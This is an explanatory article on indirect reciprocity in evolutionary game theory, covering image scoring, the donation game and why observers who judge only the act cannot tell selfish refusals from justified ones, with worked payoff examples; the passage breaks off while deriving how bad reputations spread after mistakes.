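# Why cooperation under indirect reciprocity is often unstable: selfish and justified defection

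## What is indirect reciprocity, and when is cooperation stable?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people help those who have a good reputation for helping others. The person who receives the help may never return it, but the helper is helped in turn by someone else who saw or heard about what they did. Buyers and sellers in online auctions rely on something similar when they trade with strangers based on ratings from earlier partners. Biologists and economists use the idea to explain why people help others they will probably never meet again. They study it mainly with evolutionary game theory, which models how behaviors spread or die out depending on how well they serve those who adopt them.

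Cooperation under indirect reciprocity can last only if people refuse to help those who never help others, since otherwise free-riders do best. But free-riders also refuse to help, and an onlooker may not be able to tell the two kinds of refusal apart. If he thinks worse of everyone who refuses, the people who keep free-riders in check lose their good reputation. Theorists have worked on this problem since at least the 1980s.

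### Where the idea comes from

Direct reciprocity, in which I help you because you helped me, is the older and simpler idea. The biologist Robert Trivers gave it its modern form in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971), which models how natural selection can favour costly help while selecting against cheaters, who take help and never return it. He applied the model to animals that clean parasites off others, to birds' warning cries and to humans.

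Under indirect reciprocity, I help you because you helped others. The biologist Richard Alexander made this idea central to a theory of moral systems in *Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). In indirect reciprocity, as he defined it, the helper expects a return "from someone other than the recipient of the beneficence". In one of his examples, A helps B, C sees this and later helps A, and A then helps C. The benefit returns to A through reputation, because group members keep assessing one another by how they treat third parties. Alexander credited Trivers with the same idea, which Trivers called "generalized reciprocity". He avoided that name because the anthropologist Marshall Sahlins had used it for one-way giving with little or no expectation of return, such as a mother nursing her child.

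Later theorists dropped the last step of the example, in which A and C meet a second time, as the mathematician Karl Sigmund explains in *The basis of morality* (2015), an essay on Alexander. In their models, C helps A, D sees this and later helps C, and so on, and no pair meets twice. Alexander also counted the success of one's group as a reward for helping, but most current work leaves that out.

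In *The Economics of Rights, Co-operation and Welfare*, first published in 1986, the economist Robert Sugden (2005) argues that conventions of mutual aid can grow out of people's dealings with one another without anyone designing them. He also introduced the idea of standing, under which people can sometimes refuse to help without losing their good reputation.

Some authors also count it as indirect reciprocity when someone for whom a stranger has held a door holds it for the next person, although reputation plays no part. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005) calls this "upstream" reciprocity and the reputation-based kind "downstream", while *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) reverses the labels. Only the reputation-based kind raises the problem of justified refusals being mistaken for selfish ones.

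### The donation game

Most models of indirect reciprocity describe help with two numbers, a cost c and a larger benefit b. In the donation game, one player, the donor, can either help another player, the recipient, or refuse. Helping, which game theorists call "cooperation", means the donor loses c and the recipient gains b. Refusing, which they call "defection", changes nothing for either player. This and all later examples use b = 3 and c = 1, so a donor who helps loses 1 and the recipient gains 3. These units represent reproductive success in biology and money in laboratory experiments.

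If the two meet only once and nobody hears of it, the donor does better by refusing, since 0 is more than −1. But when two people each take one turn as donor and one as recipient, both earn less if both refuse than if both help. The table gives what you earn over the two turns.

| | The other helps | The other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | −1 |
| You refuse | 3 | 0 |

In this situation, known as the Prisoner's Dilemma, you earn 1 more by refusing, whatever the other person does. The same is true for the other person, so you both refuse and end with 0, although you could have had 2 each.

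Repeated interaction between the same two people can make helping worthwhile. Suppose that after each round another follows with probability w, and that your partner plays Tit For Tat, which means helping in the first round and then copying what the other player did in the round before. If you always refuse, you get 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards. If you also play Tit For Tat, you get 2 in every round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − w). That exceeds 3 whenever w is above 1/3, the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b.

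Under indirect reciprocity, the victim of a refusal never meets the refuser again, so someone else must impose the loss. Nowak and Sigmund note that this makes no difference in principle, since a player who cares only about payoffs does not mind who supplies them. In practice, the others must know who refused in order to direct the loss at that person. Sigmund's essay on Alexander reports a colleague's remark that direct reciprocity requires a face and indirect reciprocity a name. Without this knowledge, people could still agree to help until somebody refuses them and to refuse everyone from then on, but the original wrongdoer would feel the effect only after many rounds, and many innocent people would suffer in the meantime.

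The standard model therefore gives each player a reputation, which is either good or bad. In the usual version, described by Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025) in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, two players are repeatedly drawn at random from a very large population and randomly assigned the roles of donor and recipient. The donor decides whether to help, and observers then update the donor's reputation but not the recipient's. Because each player plays many games, a donor who gives up 1 to help today can recover that loss later, when others help them because of their good reputation.

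### Action rules and assessment rules

In this model, a donor uses an action rule to decide whether to help, based on the reputations of those involved. Observers then use an assessment rule to assign the donor a reputation. Together, the two rules make up a social norm.

Three strategies come up constantly. ALLC players always help and ALLD players never do, regardless of the recipient's reputation. A discriminator (DISC) helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. DISC, which some authors call the conditional cooperator, is the counterpart of Tit For Tat for people who do not meet twice.

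Assessment rules differ in how much observers take into account. Theorists sort them by "order":

| Order of assessment | What observers consider | Situations to distinguish | Possible rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The act alone | 2 | 4 |
| Second | The act and the recipient's reputation | 4 | 16 |
| Third | The act, the recipient's reputation and the donor's own previous reputation | 8 | 256 |

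The last column follows from the one before it. A rule assigns "good" or "bad" to each situation, so two situations allow 2 × 2 = 4 rules, and eight allow 2⁸ = 256. Of the four first-order rules, two ignore the act and one rewards refusing. Nowak and Sigmund think only the remaining rule, called image scoring, makes sense. Under it, helping always earns a good reputation and refusing always earns a bad one.

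An action rule can depend on both the recipient's reputation and the donor's own. Each reputation is either good or bad, which gives four situations and 16 possible rules. Under one of these rules, donors help recipients with a good reputation, and when their own reputation is bad, they help anyone to restore it. Combining the 16 action rules with 256 assessment rules gives 4,096 possible norms, though Sigmund notes that most of them are nonsensical.

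### Two refusals that look alike

Ben's car won't start, so he asks his neighbour Ana, who owns jump leads, for five minutes' help. She says no, although Ben has helped start half the cars on the street this winter. Dora has the same trouble and asks Carl, who also says no. Dora owns jump leads too, but she has never used them to help anyone.

Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, who has a good reputation, and Carl refuses to help Dora, who has a bad one. Ana's refusal is selfish defection, which means refusing a recipient with a good reputation. Carl's is justified defection, because a population of discriminators prescribes refusing recipients with bad reputations. Panchanathan and Boyd named their 2003 paper *A tale of two defectors* after such a pair. An observer who sees only the two refusals can't tell them apart, because the difference lies entirely in what Ben and Dora did earlier. Even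 if the observer knew about that, it wouldn't count under a first-order rule, which judges donors only by whether they helped.

A defection is "justified" if the recipient has a bad reputation, whatever the donor's motive. Carl may have refused Dora because of her record or for some unrelated reason. An ALLD player who refuses a bad recipient also commits justified defection, even though it would have refused Ben too. The word also doesn't imply that Dora deserves her reputation. She may have got it by refusing another free-rider, in which case a fair observer would have to check that person's past as well, and perhaps go back further still.

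### Mistakes, and who knows what

People in these models make three kinds of mistake.

An execution error occurs, with probability e, when a donor intends to help but fails to, perhaps for lack of resources. The recipient actually goes without the 3, and the donor keeps the 1. Donors who intend not to help never help by accident.

With a perception error, probability δ, the act itself goes as intended but an observer mistakes it, taking help for refusal or refusal for help. An assessment error, probability μ, comes later still, when a donor receives the opposite of the reputation that the rule prescribes. If R is 1 where the rule prescribes "good" and 0 where it prescribes "bad", the chance that the donor actually ends up good is

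(1 − μ)R + μ(1 − R).

With μ = 0.05, a donor who should get a good reputation gets one 95% of the time, and a donor who should get a bad reputation gets a good one 5% of the time. Glynatsi and colleagues point out that because every donor has some chance of getting either reputation, the population's long-run behaviour no longer depends on its initial reputations.

Perception and assessment errors often have the same effect, but not always. Suppose a rule keeps a good donor good after he meets a bad recipient, whether he helps or refuses. A perception error then does no harm, because both acts lead to the same assessment, but an assessment error can still give him a bad reputation.

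How far an error spreads depends on whether people share their opinions. Under public assessment, everyone holds the same view of each person. For example, a single observer may watch each encounter and pass on a verdict that everyone else adopts, so if that observer errs, the whole population is wrong together. Under private assessment, each observer keeps his own view. In a group of 100, public assessment requires only 100 reputations, while private assessment requires a 100-by-100 table of what each person thinks of each. *Effect of assessment error and private information on stern-judging in indirect reciprocity* (2013) traces disagreement to two sources, different information and misperception. Once opinions differ, the same refusal to help Dora can seem justified to an observer who thinks badly of her and selfish to another who thinks well of her.

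### What "stable" means

Evolutionary game theory assumes that strategies which earn more become more common, either through inheritance or because people copy the successful. Players don't need to reason well for this to happen. To test a strategy, theorists imagine a population in which everybody uses it (the residents) and add a few mutants, who use a different one. Because mutants are rare, nearly all interactions are with residents, so theorists compare what a mutant and a resident each earn when they interact with residents.

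A population of ALLC players is unstable. Over one turn in each role, residents earn 2, while a lone ALLD player earns 3 because it receives help without giving any. ALLD therefore invades, meaning that it spreads when rare. A population of ALLD players is stable, because residents earn 0 while a lone ALLC player loses 1 each time it helps and gets nothing back. Since universal refusal is stable, stability alone doesn't make a norm desirable. Researchers look for a norm that no mutant can invade and under which residents help one another nearly all the time when errors are rare.

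A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it earns more than any rare alternative, so that selection removes the alternative. Glynatsi and colleagues use this strict definition. Sigmund describes a weaker one, which requires only that no dissident minority does better. Under public assessment, a single mutant cannot change how the population assigns reputations, so Glynatsi and colleagues need to consider only mutants with a different action rule. A norm that is stable against these mutants may still be vulnerable to people who judge by other standards, as Sigmund warns.

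The strict and weak versions differ in how they treat ties. When two strategies earn the same payoff, selection favours neither, and their shares of the population change by chance, a process called neutral drift. Drift is strongest in small populations, and simulations of indirect reciprocity typically have only 50 to 100 players, about the size of a hunter-gatherer band.

Cooperation can be unstable in two ways. A mutant may earn more than the residents and spread, or a harmless mutant may earn the same, spread by drift, and let in another mutant that the residents alone would have kept out. Nowak and Sigmund describe the second case for a population of discriminators. As long as nobody makes mistakes and everyone is good, DISC players always help, and an ALLC player among them behaves the same way and earns the same payoff of 2. Suppose that ALLC drifts up to half the population and an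 ALLD player with a bad reputation arrives. Every DISC donor refuses him, but every ALLC donor gives him 3, so he averages 1.5 for each turn as recipient and loses nothing by helping, since he never helps. Among discriminators alone he would get nothing. Whether 1.5 is enough for him to spread depends on what the helpers around him earn, which depends on how observers judge the discriminators who refuse him.

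## What did image scoring promise, and how did its populations behave?

Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (two papers under one cover), introduced image scoring and studied how populations of discriminators, unconditional helpers and defectors change under it. They claimed that natural selection could favour costly help even if no two people ever met twice, provided that people had a good enough chance of knowing one another's record. They called the emergence of indirect reciprocity "a decisive step for the evolution of human societies".

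Earlier results were less encouraging. In 1989, Boyd and Richerson modelled help passed around a closed loop of people until it returned to the first donor, and found that cooperation needs small, long-lasting loops. Nowak and Sigmund thought this was because people in the model had no image scores.

### Scores, thresholds and the first run

In the first paper, a player's image score is a whole number between −5 and +5. Each player starts life at 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing. All players know each other's scores.

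A strategy is a number k between −5 and +6, and a donor helps if the recipient's score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everyone (ALLC) and a player with k = +6 helps no one (ALLD). Players with values in between discriminate, more strictly as k rises. A player with k = 0 helps newcomers, whose score is 0, and refuses, roughly, anyone who has refused more often than they have helped. A player with k = 1 refuses newcomers too, so in a population of such players nobody could ever earn a first point. Nowak and Sigmund therefore count strategies with k of 0 or less as cooperative.

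Their first simulation has 100 players. In each generation the program draws 125 random pairs of one donor and one recipient, so a player takes part in 2.5 interactions on average, and some take part in none. The benefit is 1 and the cost is 0.1, a ratio of ten, which favors cooperation much more than b = 3 and c = 1. At the end of the generation, players leave offspring in proportion to the points they collected. The offspring inherit the strategy but start with a score of 0.

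The run began with a random mix of strategies. After 10 generations the strategies k = −1, 0, +2 and +5 had become more common, so some of the early winners were defectors in practice. By generation 20 the strategies −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 nearly everyone played k = 0, the strictest of the cooperative strategies, and at generation 166 it was the only one left.

This run had no mutation, so no new strategy could arise to compete with k = 0 after generation 166. It shows that discriminators can win from a mixed start, but not that they can remain dominant when new strategies appear. Without mutation, one strategy always took over eventually, and it was more likely to be cooperative if players interacted more often. About two interactions per lifetime could be enough for a cooperative strategy to take over. This is surprising because a defector with two interactions can suffer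 for his refusal only if he is first a donor and then a recipient, which happens one time in four.

### The cycle

Nowak and Sigmund then let one child in a thousand take a random strategy instead of its parent's, so a population of 100 produced a new mutant about every ten generations. They also raised the number of pairs to 300 per generation, or six interactions per player, and followed the population for ten million generations.

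Cooperation never became stable. Populations playing k = 0 or k = −1 cooperated for long periods, but strategies such as k = −4 and k = −5, which help almost anyone, slowly drifted in. Once these were common, defectors with k = 4 or 5 could exploit them and took over. Discriminators later displaced the defectors, and the cycle began again.

When the simulation was run without unconditional cooperators, cooperative populations lasted much longer. This is the first paper's best evidence for what drives the cycle. Mutation still introduced defectors in those runs, but they had no unconditional cooperators to exploit.

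### When only some people see each act

Nowak and Sigmund acknowledged that a village of 100 in which everyone knows every refusal is not very realistic. In further runs, about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction, and only they and the recipient updated the donor's score. Assessment was therefore private: each player kept his own list of scores and gave 0 to anyone he knew nothing about. There were ten times as many pairs as players, so each player had about 20 interactions.

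| Players in the group | Share who observe an act | Average share of cooperative strategies |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 1/2 | 90% |
| 50 | about 1/5 | 47% |
| 100 | about 1/10 | 18% |

A defector in the largest group is a stranger to many of the people he meets, and players with k of 0 or less help strangers. Nowak and Sigmund concluded that larger groups need more interactions per person before discriminators can tell whom to refuse. Because the number of observers was ten in every run, the runs can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of the share of players who are informed. A large group in which gossip spreads efficiently might sustain cooperation as well as a small one.

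Other simulations included donors who considered their own score as well as the recipient's. Some of these strategies stop helping once their own score is high, since raising it further would bring no benefit. Others help anyone, however low the recipient's score, while their own score is low. When everyone knew all scores, donors helped in 55% of interactions with the first kind of strategy and 70% with the second. In groups of 20 with about ten observers, they helped in 57% and 80%. The second kind lets players regain lost points, but it also helps defectors, and ALLD was the most common single strategy in those runs, even though cooperative strategies together outnumbered it. When donors considered only their own score, cooperation fell below 0.1%.

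### How well must people know each other?

Simulations cover only particular settings, so to find general conditions, Nowak and Sigmund simplified the model to two scores, good and bad. A player's score depends only on what he did when he was last a donor. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient. Another round follows with probability w, so there are 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A discriminator knows the recipient's score with probability q and otherwise assumes the recipient is good.

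The second paper gives a reason for so much trust. Suppose some discriminators are more willing than others to help a stranger. Helping a stranger costs c, but it earns the giver a good score, so every discriminator he meets next will help him. The paper compares this first gift to "an entrance fee to the club". When discriminators make up more than c/b of the population, the expected benefit exceeds the cost, so the more trusting type spreads.

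Now put a single defector among discriminators who know a recipient's score with probability q. He saves c every time he is a donor. After his first refusal he has a bad score, and from then on he loses b whenever he is a recipient and the donor knows about him, which comes to qb on average. Refusing is a bad bargain in the long run if qb is greater than c, that is, if

q > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, a donor must know the recipient's score more than one time in three. Nowak and Sigmund note that this resembles Hamilton's rule, with acquaintance in place of relatedness. Hamilton's rule allows costly help between relatives when their relatedness exceeds c/b.

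The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A defector counts as good until he first acts as a donor, and if life is short, the help he receives before then may leave him with a higher payoff than those who cooperate. The average number of rounds must therefore also exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With the first simulation's values of b = 1 and c = 0.1, and all scores known, this threshold is only about 1.2 rounds.

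Discriminators must also be common enough. Take again a mix of discriminators and ALLC players, with all scores known and a long life. If discriminators are half the population, a known defector's 1.5 falls short of the 2 that an ALLC player earns, so he cannot spread. If they are a third he gets 2 as well, and below a third he does better than the helpers and takes over. The exact threshold, which allows for the defector's good start and for ignorance, is a share of

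c(2 − w)/(bwq).

For b = 3 and c = 1 the two formulas give the following.

| Chance q of knowing a score | Average rounds needed | Share of discriminators needed if life lasts 10 rounds on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 2 | 41% |
| 0.75 | more than 2.6 | 54% |
| 0.5 | more than 5 | 81% |
| 0.4 | more than 11 | no share is enough |
| 1/3 or less | no number is enough | no share is enough |

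The threshold also helps explain why cooperation kept coming back in the long simulation. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and six rounds, it is about 14%. If the formula roughly holds for whole-number scores too, 14 discriminators in a population of 100 that otherwise defects are enough for cooperation to recover, and chance will eventually produce that many. Recovery was easy largely because the benefit was ten times the cost. With b = 3 and c = 1, it would take 47 discriminators.

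### What the model leaves open

Nowak and Sigmund proved that defectors cannot invade when the share of discriminators is above the threshold, even if everyone else helps unconditionally. They called discriminators "evolutionarily stable" for this reason, but the proof covers only invasion by ALLD. Discriminators do not meet the strict definition against ALLC, because the two types earn the same once the defectors are gone. Their shares then drift, and nothing in the model keeps discriminators above the threshold.

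The second paper also treats a game with a fixed number of rounds, in which everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round. With two rounds, b = 3 and c = 1, defectors die out at once if more than two thirds of the population are discriminators, and take over if fewer than half are. Between a half and two thirds, defectors spread for a while and then vanish, leaving a population with more discriminators than before. Discriminators gain on ALLC in the meantime because they save c by refusing to help defectors in the second round, when a lost score can no longer hurt them.

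Oddly, defectors win only if they turn up rarely enough for the share of discriminators to drift from above two thirds to below a half between their appearances. If they turn up often, they keep pushing that share back to a safe level. Nowak and Sigmund found much the same with more than two rounds, but if each round is followed by another with a constant probability, the middle zone disappears and a single threshold remains.

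### The price of punishing

Both papers mention the difficulty that later became the main objection to image scoring. A discriminator who refuses to help a low scorer "pays for this by having his own score reduced", as the first paper's summary puts it. Carl loses a point when he refuses Dora, just as Ana does when she refuses Ben, and the next discriminator Carl meets may turn him away. Nowak and Sigmund did not ask in 1998 whether a selfish player would do better to help Dora and keep his point. In their 2005 review they called discriminating "paradoxical" because refusing lowers the discriminator's own score. They linked the paradox to the drift towards ALLC, since someone who cares only about his own score will help everybody, as an unconditional altruist does. The problem is now called the "scoring dilemma", and *A model of local and global reciprocity* (Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues,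 2026) resolves it by adding direct reciprocity among neighbours.

Bad scores can also spread from one discriminator to another. Nowak and Sigmund studied a population where everyone plays k = 0 but some players start with a score below 0. If everyone starts below 0, nobody ever helps, even though the population contains no defectors. In their numerical runs, the population still reached full cooperation as long as no more than about 74% of players started below 0.

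They knew that Sugden's idea of standing offered a remedy, and believed it was a good approximation to how people actually behave. They preferred image scoring for their model because, they wrote, it is less demanding "and still works". An observer who applies standing with incomplete information may mistake a deserved refusal for a selfish one and pass the mistake on to others.

Image scoring worked in a model whose donors never failed to help by accident, and Sigmund later helped show how much depended on that assumption. In *Indirect reciprocity, image-scoring and moral hazard*, Brandt and Sigmund (2005) let intended help sometimes fail and kept q constant through life. Wherever ALLC and discriminators earned the same, defectors then did too, and small random changes were enough to let defectors take over.

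## Why does it not pay to refuse a defector when observers see only the act?

Dora asks Carl for his jump leads. Lending them would lower his payoff by 1. Under image scoring, it would also raise his score by a point, while refusing would lower it by a point. These effects are the same whatever Dora's record. The biologists Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein based their case against image scoring on this observation in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity* (2001). They argued that a donor's choice affects his future only through his own score, so he has no reason to look at the recipient's.

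Discriminators consider the recipient's reputation, and they lose by acting on it. Carl should help both Dora and Ben if a reputation point is worth more to him than what he gives up by helping, and refuse both if it is worth less. Refusing Dora makes free-riding less profitable, which benefits everyone she might have exploited, but only Carl loses the point.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) came to the same conclusion in *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity*. They write that under image scoring, helping some partners and refusing others can be optimal only for someone who is completely indifferent between the two acts.

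### Living off a good score

If only his own score matters, a selfish player should base his decisions on it. Leimar and Hammerstein considered such a player in Nowak and Sigmund's original model, where scores are whole numbers and everyone starts at 0. This player helps only when his own score is below a threshold h, whoever the recipient is. With h = 1, he helps at a score of 0 or less and refuses at 1 or more.

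One such player can invade a population where everyone else plays k = 0 and so helps anyone whose score is at least 0. On his first turn as donor he helps and rises to 1. On his second he refuses and drops back to 0, and he keeps alternating. His score never falls below 0, so the others always help him, yet he helps only about half the time. With b = 3 and c = 1, a resident earns 2 over one turn in each role, while he averages 2.5. His advantage is half of c and doesn't depend on b, so even a very large benefit doesn't prevent the invasion. He can also invade when no one makes mistakes.

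This trick requires a second turn as donor. In Nowak and Sigmund's first simulation, players were donors only 1.25 times on average, and roughly two in three never got a second turn, so there was little to gain from it. In their long simulation, players had three turns on average, so a typical player using the trick would have helped, refused and helped again.

The h = 1 strategy also keeps its advantage as it becomes common. As long as no score falls below 0, k = 0 players help everyone, and h = 1 players ignore the recipient's score. Both types therefore receive the same amount of help, but h = 1 players help half as often. If no other strategy appears, they replace the discriminators completely. Each player then earns 1 instead of 2 because everyone helps only half the time. Since no one considers the recipient's score any more, a player who never helps earns 1.5, and that strategy takes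 over in turn. This fits Nowak and Sigmund's finding that cooperation all but vanished when donors considered only their own score.

The h = 1 player refuses recipients with good scores. Observers correctly take a point off his score, but the loss does him no harm because k = 0 donors treat scores of 0 and 1 alike. This weakness of image scoring is unrelated to confusing selfish and justified defection. Clark and colleagues met a similar difficulty in their own model, in which a record counts a player's refusals and stays good up to a fixed limit. If the limit is too high, a player with a very clean record can refuse safely for a long time.

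With only two reputations, good and bad, a player can't build up enough standing to stay good after even one refusal. Carl therefore still loses his good reputation by refusing Dora.

### How image scoring fared in simulations

Leimar and Hammerstein also ran simulations comparing a single isolated group with groups linked by gene flow, meaning that some offspring settle outside their parents' group. Players helped much less often when offspring moved between groups.

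A donor faces the same incentives in both cases, so incentives alone can't explain the difference, and chance probably does. In a small isolated group, drift can make discriminators common and keep them common for a while, even if selection is against them. Migration joins the groups into a larger population, where chance matters less, and it carries exploiters into groups where none had yet arisen. If chance does explain the difference, drift may also account for some of the cooperation in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, which used a single small group.

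When scores are whole numbers, discriminators suffer both from players who exploit surplus score and from Carl's problem, and it is hard to tell how much harm each does. A model with only two reputations removes the exploiters and leaves only Carl's problem.

### What a good name is worth

Glynatsi and colleagues use such a model to work out exactly which norms are stable. Their method depends on one quantity, Δv, the value of a good reputation. If two players are alike except that one has a good reputation now and the other a bad one, Δv is the difference between the total amounts they can expect to earn from now on.

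For a population of discriminators under image scoring, Δv is easy to find. Reputation matters only to a recipient, who gets b if he is good and nothing if he is bad. As Glynatsi and colleagues point out, it also doesn't last beyond the player's next turn as donor, because observers then give him a new one. In his next game, the player is equally likely to be recipient or donor:

- If he is the recipient, a good name brings him b more than a bad one. He keeps the name, so he still has the advantage Δv afterwards.
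- If he is the donor, he pays the same whichever name he has, and observers replace the name. The advantage is gone.

So Δv = ½(b + Δv) + ½ × 0, which gives

Δv = b.

A player can expect one turn as recipient before his next turn as donor, and a good name is worth b (here, 3) on that turn.

### When helping is the best reply

Write R(C) for the chance that observers judge a donor good if he helps, and R(D) for the chance that they judge him good if he refuses. A donor who helps pays c and can expect R(C)Δv from his reputation. One who refuses pays nothing and can expect R(D)Δv. Helping is therefore the best reply exactly when

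[R(C) − R(D)]Δv > c.

When the left side is smaller than c, refusing is the best reply. R(C) and R(D) may depend on both players' reputations, so there are four cases to check, since the donor and the recipient can each be good or bad. Glynatsi and colleagues prove that a norm is evolutionarily stable if and only if its action rule prescribes the better act in all four.

For discriminators under image scoring with an assessment error of μ = 0.05, R(C) is 0.95 and R(D) is 0.05, so helping raises the donor's expected future payoff by (0.95 − 0.05) × 3 = 2.7.

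| Recipient | Cost of helping | Expected gain from reputation | Net gain from helping | What a discriminator does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben (good) | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | Helps |
| Dora (bad) | 1 | 2.7 | 1.7 | Refuses |

A discriminator gives up 1.7 every time he refuses someone like Dora.

The same reasoning applies to every first-order assessment rule. If observers consider only the act, neither R(C) nor R(D) depends on the recipient, so the left side of the condition is a single number. If that number is above c, the strict best reply is to help everyone, and if it is below c, the best reply is to help no one.

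Of the 16 possible action rules, 14 prescribe help in some situations and refusal in others. For any of these to be stable, the value of the reputation gained by helping would have to be both above and below c, which is impossible. The other two rules are ALLC, which always helps, and ALLD, which always refuses. In a population of either, reputation doesn't affect who gets help, so a good reputation has no value and refusing gives the higher payoff. ALLC is therefore unstable, and ALLD is the only action rule that is strictly stable under first-order assessment.

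Observers can't make Carl strictly prefer helping Ben and refusing Dora just by being more lenient, because the theorem also covers rules that assign reputations by chance. If observers mean to let half of all refusals pass without a bad mark, R(D) is 0.5, the gain from helping is 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, and Carl still does better by helping Dora. If they mean to let 80% pass, the gain drops to 0.54, and he does better by refusing Ben too. Somewhere in between, the gain is exactly 1 and donors are indifferent between helping and refusing. Takahashi (2010) shows that cooperation can rest on this kind of indifference. To create a strict preference, observers would have to treat refusing Ben and refusing Dora differently, which takes at least second-order assessment.

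### Whom you help makes no difference

With image scoring and μ = 0.05, about half of the discriminators have a bad reputation at any time, because a donor who refuses a bad recipient usually gets a bad reputation too. (If g is the share with a good reputation, then g = 0.95g + 0.05(1 − g), so g = 0.5.) The table gives the average payoffs of a few rare strategies in a population of discriminators, over one turn in each role.

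| Rare player | Share of recipients he helps | Chance that he is good | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | All | 95% | 1.85 |
| Discriminator | Half, the good ones | 50% | 1.00 |
| Reverse discriminator | Half, the bad ones | 50% | 1.00 |
| Coin-tosser | Half, at random | 50% | 1.00 |
| ALLD | None | 5% | 0.15 |

When observers see only the act, a player's payoff depends on how often he helps, not on whom he helps. Someone who helps only people with bad reputations does exactly as well as a discriminator, and so does someone who tosses a coin. Each extra act of help is worth 1.7 to the player, so whoever helps everyone, including defectors, earns the most.

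ALLC therefore spreads among these discriminators because it earns more, whereas in a population without errors it could only drift.

### The threshold that keeps defectors out

Glynatsi and colleagues consider one established strategy and one rare mutant at a time, but we can also work out what happens as ALLC becomes common. Only discriminators respond to reputation, so if they make up a share x of the population, a good name is worth xb instead of b. With the same numbers, helping is worthwhile only if 0.9 × 3x is more than 1, so x must be above about 37%.

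When discriminators make up more than 37% of the population, unconditional helpers (ALLC) earn the most and defectors (ALLD) the least. Below 37%, the order is reversed. Discriminators earn an intermediate payoff in both cases, so selection first replaces them with unconditional helpers and then, once too few discriminators are left, favours defectors.

Nowak and Sigmund's own threshold can be read in the same way. In their model another round follows only with probability w, so a good name is worth less than b. If V is its value just after a turn as donor, in a population made up entirely of well-informed discriminators, then V = w × ½(b + V), which gives V = wb/(2 − w). But only a share x of donors discriminate, and they know the recipient's score only with probability q. Helping therefore pays when xqV is greater than c, or

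x > c(2 − w)/(bwq).

This is the same share of discriminators that Nowak and Sigmund found necessary to keep defectors out. A defector does worse than those who help only when a good name gains a player more than they give up by helping. In that case, a discriminator also loses by refusing Dora. So under image scoring, discriminators can keep defectors out only when each of them would do better to stop discriminating.

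### Agents that learn to discriminate

A recent result might seem to contradict this. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study agents that use reinforcement learning, which means that they try out different acts and come to favour those that have paid off. Under image scoring, they find, discriminating is stable if and only if

γq > c/b,

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight an agent gives to future payoffs, and q is again the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 0.9 and q = 0.5, the left side is 0.45 and the right side 0.33, so discriminators should be stable. In their simulation, agents that at first refused everyone did learn to discriminate.

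But the program made these agents always refuse bad recipients, so they learned only whether to help good ones. Geng and colleagues' test for stability resembles that of Glynatsi and colleagues. Each prescribed act must earn strictly more than the alternative. If the agents could also choose how to treat bad recipients, discriminating would fail this test. Helping a bad recipient lowers the donor's payoff by the same amount as helping a good one and earns the same good reputation, so whenever the inequality makes it worthwhile to help Ben, it makes it worthwhile to help Dora too. Geng and colleagues note that under image scoring, punishing a bad recipient looks the same as exploiting a good one. Their condition shows when the prospect of refusal is enough to deter selfish defection, assuming everyone reliably refuses bad recipients.

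### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that payoffs are additive, meaning that helping lowers the helper's payoff by c whatever the other player does. Clark and colleagues call the donation game a "knife-edge case" for this reason. In their model, two players act at the same time, and helping may lower the helper's payoff more when the partner doesn't help. Mobbing a predator, for example, is much less dangerous when others join in. A partner's record then matters because it helps a player predict whether the partner will help.

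Suppose that helping lowers your payoff by 1 if your partner helps too and by 3 if he doesn't, and that the better reputation you gain is worth 2.7 either way. You then do better by helping partners who you expect will help you and refusing the others, even though observers judge only your act. Clark and colleagues find that records of a player's own acts can't support cooperation in which everyone strictly prefers to follow the rule if helping a defector lowers your payoff by no more than helping a cooperator does.

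The population must also be large and well mixed. In a small group, Carl may meet Dora again, and she may remember what he did. Helping her also strengthens a competitor, which matters because selection compares payoffs. But this effect is weak. In a group of 100, a gift of 3 raises the average payoff of the other 99 by only about 0.03, far less than the 1.7 Carl would gain.

Reputations in the proof are public and either good or bad, but neither assumption seems essential to Carl's problem. Observers with private opinions still judge him by his act alone, so Dora's record doesn't affect what any of them will think of him. If there are more than two possible scores, the value of a point to Carl depends on his own score, as the h = 1 player shows, but not on Dora's.

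Strict stability matters more. Under the weaker definition a tie is enough, and conditional cooperation can survive wherever donors are exactly indifferent.

The theorem also requires occasional mistakes, so that all four combinations of reputations occur. If all discriminators start out good and no one makes mistakes, Carl never meets anyone like Dora, so his readiness to refuse her does him no harm.

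## What do mistakes add to the problem?

As long as nobody makes a mistake, discriminators who all have good reputations behave like unconditional helpers (ALLC), so ALLC can spread among them only by drift. A single mistake changes this because it gives someone a bad reputation, and discriminators then refuse to help that person.

### How a bad name spreads

Ana means to lend Ben her jump leads, but they are broken. Observers see only that Ben got no help, so under image scoring Ana gets a bad name. When she needs help herself, Carl turns her away, as a discriminator should, and he gets a bad name too. Then somebody turns Carl away. Even if Ana has by now recovered her good name by helping a neighbour, someone on the street still has a bad one, although nobody has been selfish.

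To see how far this goes, suppose that in each round everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient, and that everyone knows everyone's reputation. Each player with a bad name then meets one donor, who refuses him and gets a bad name. So bad names never become fewer, and accidents add new ones. If g is the share of players with a good name, a donor ends the round with a good name only if his recipient had one and his help did not fail:

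next g = (1 − e)g.

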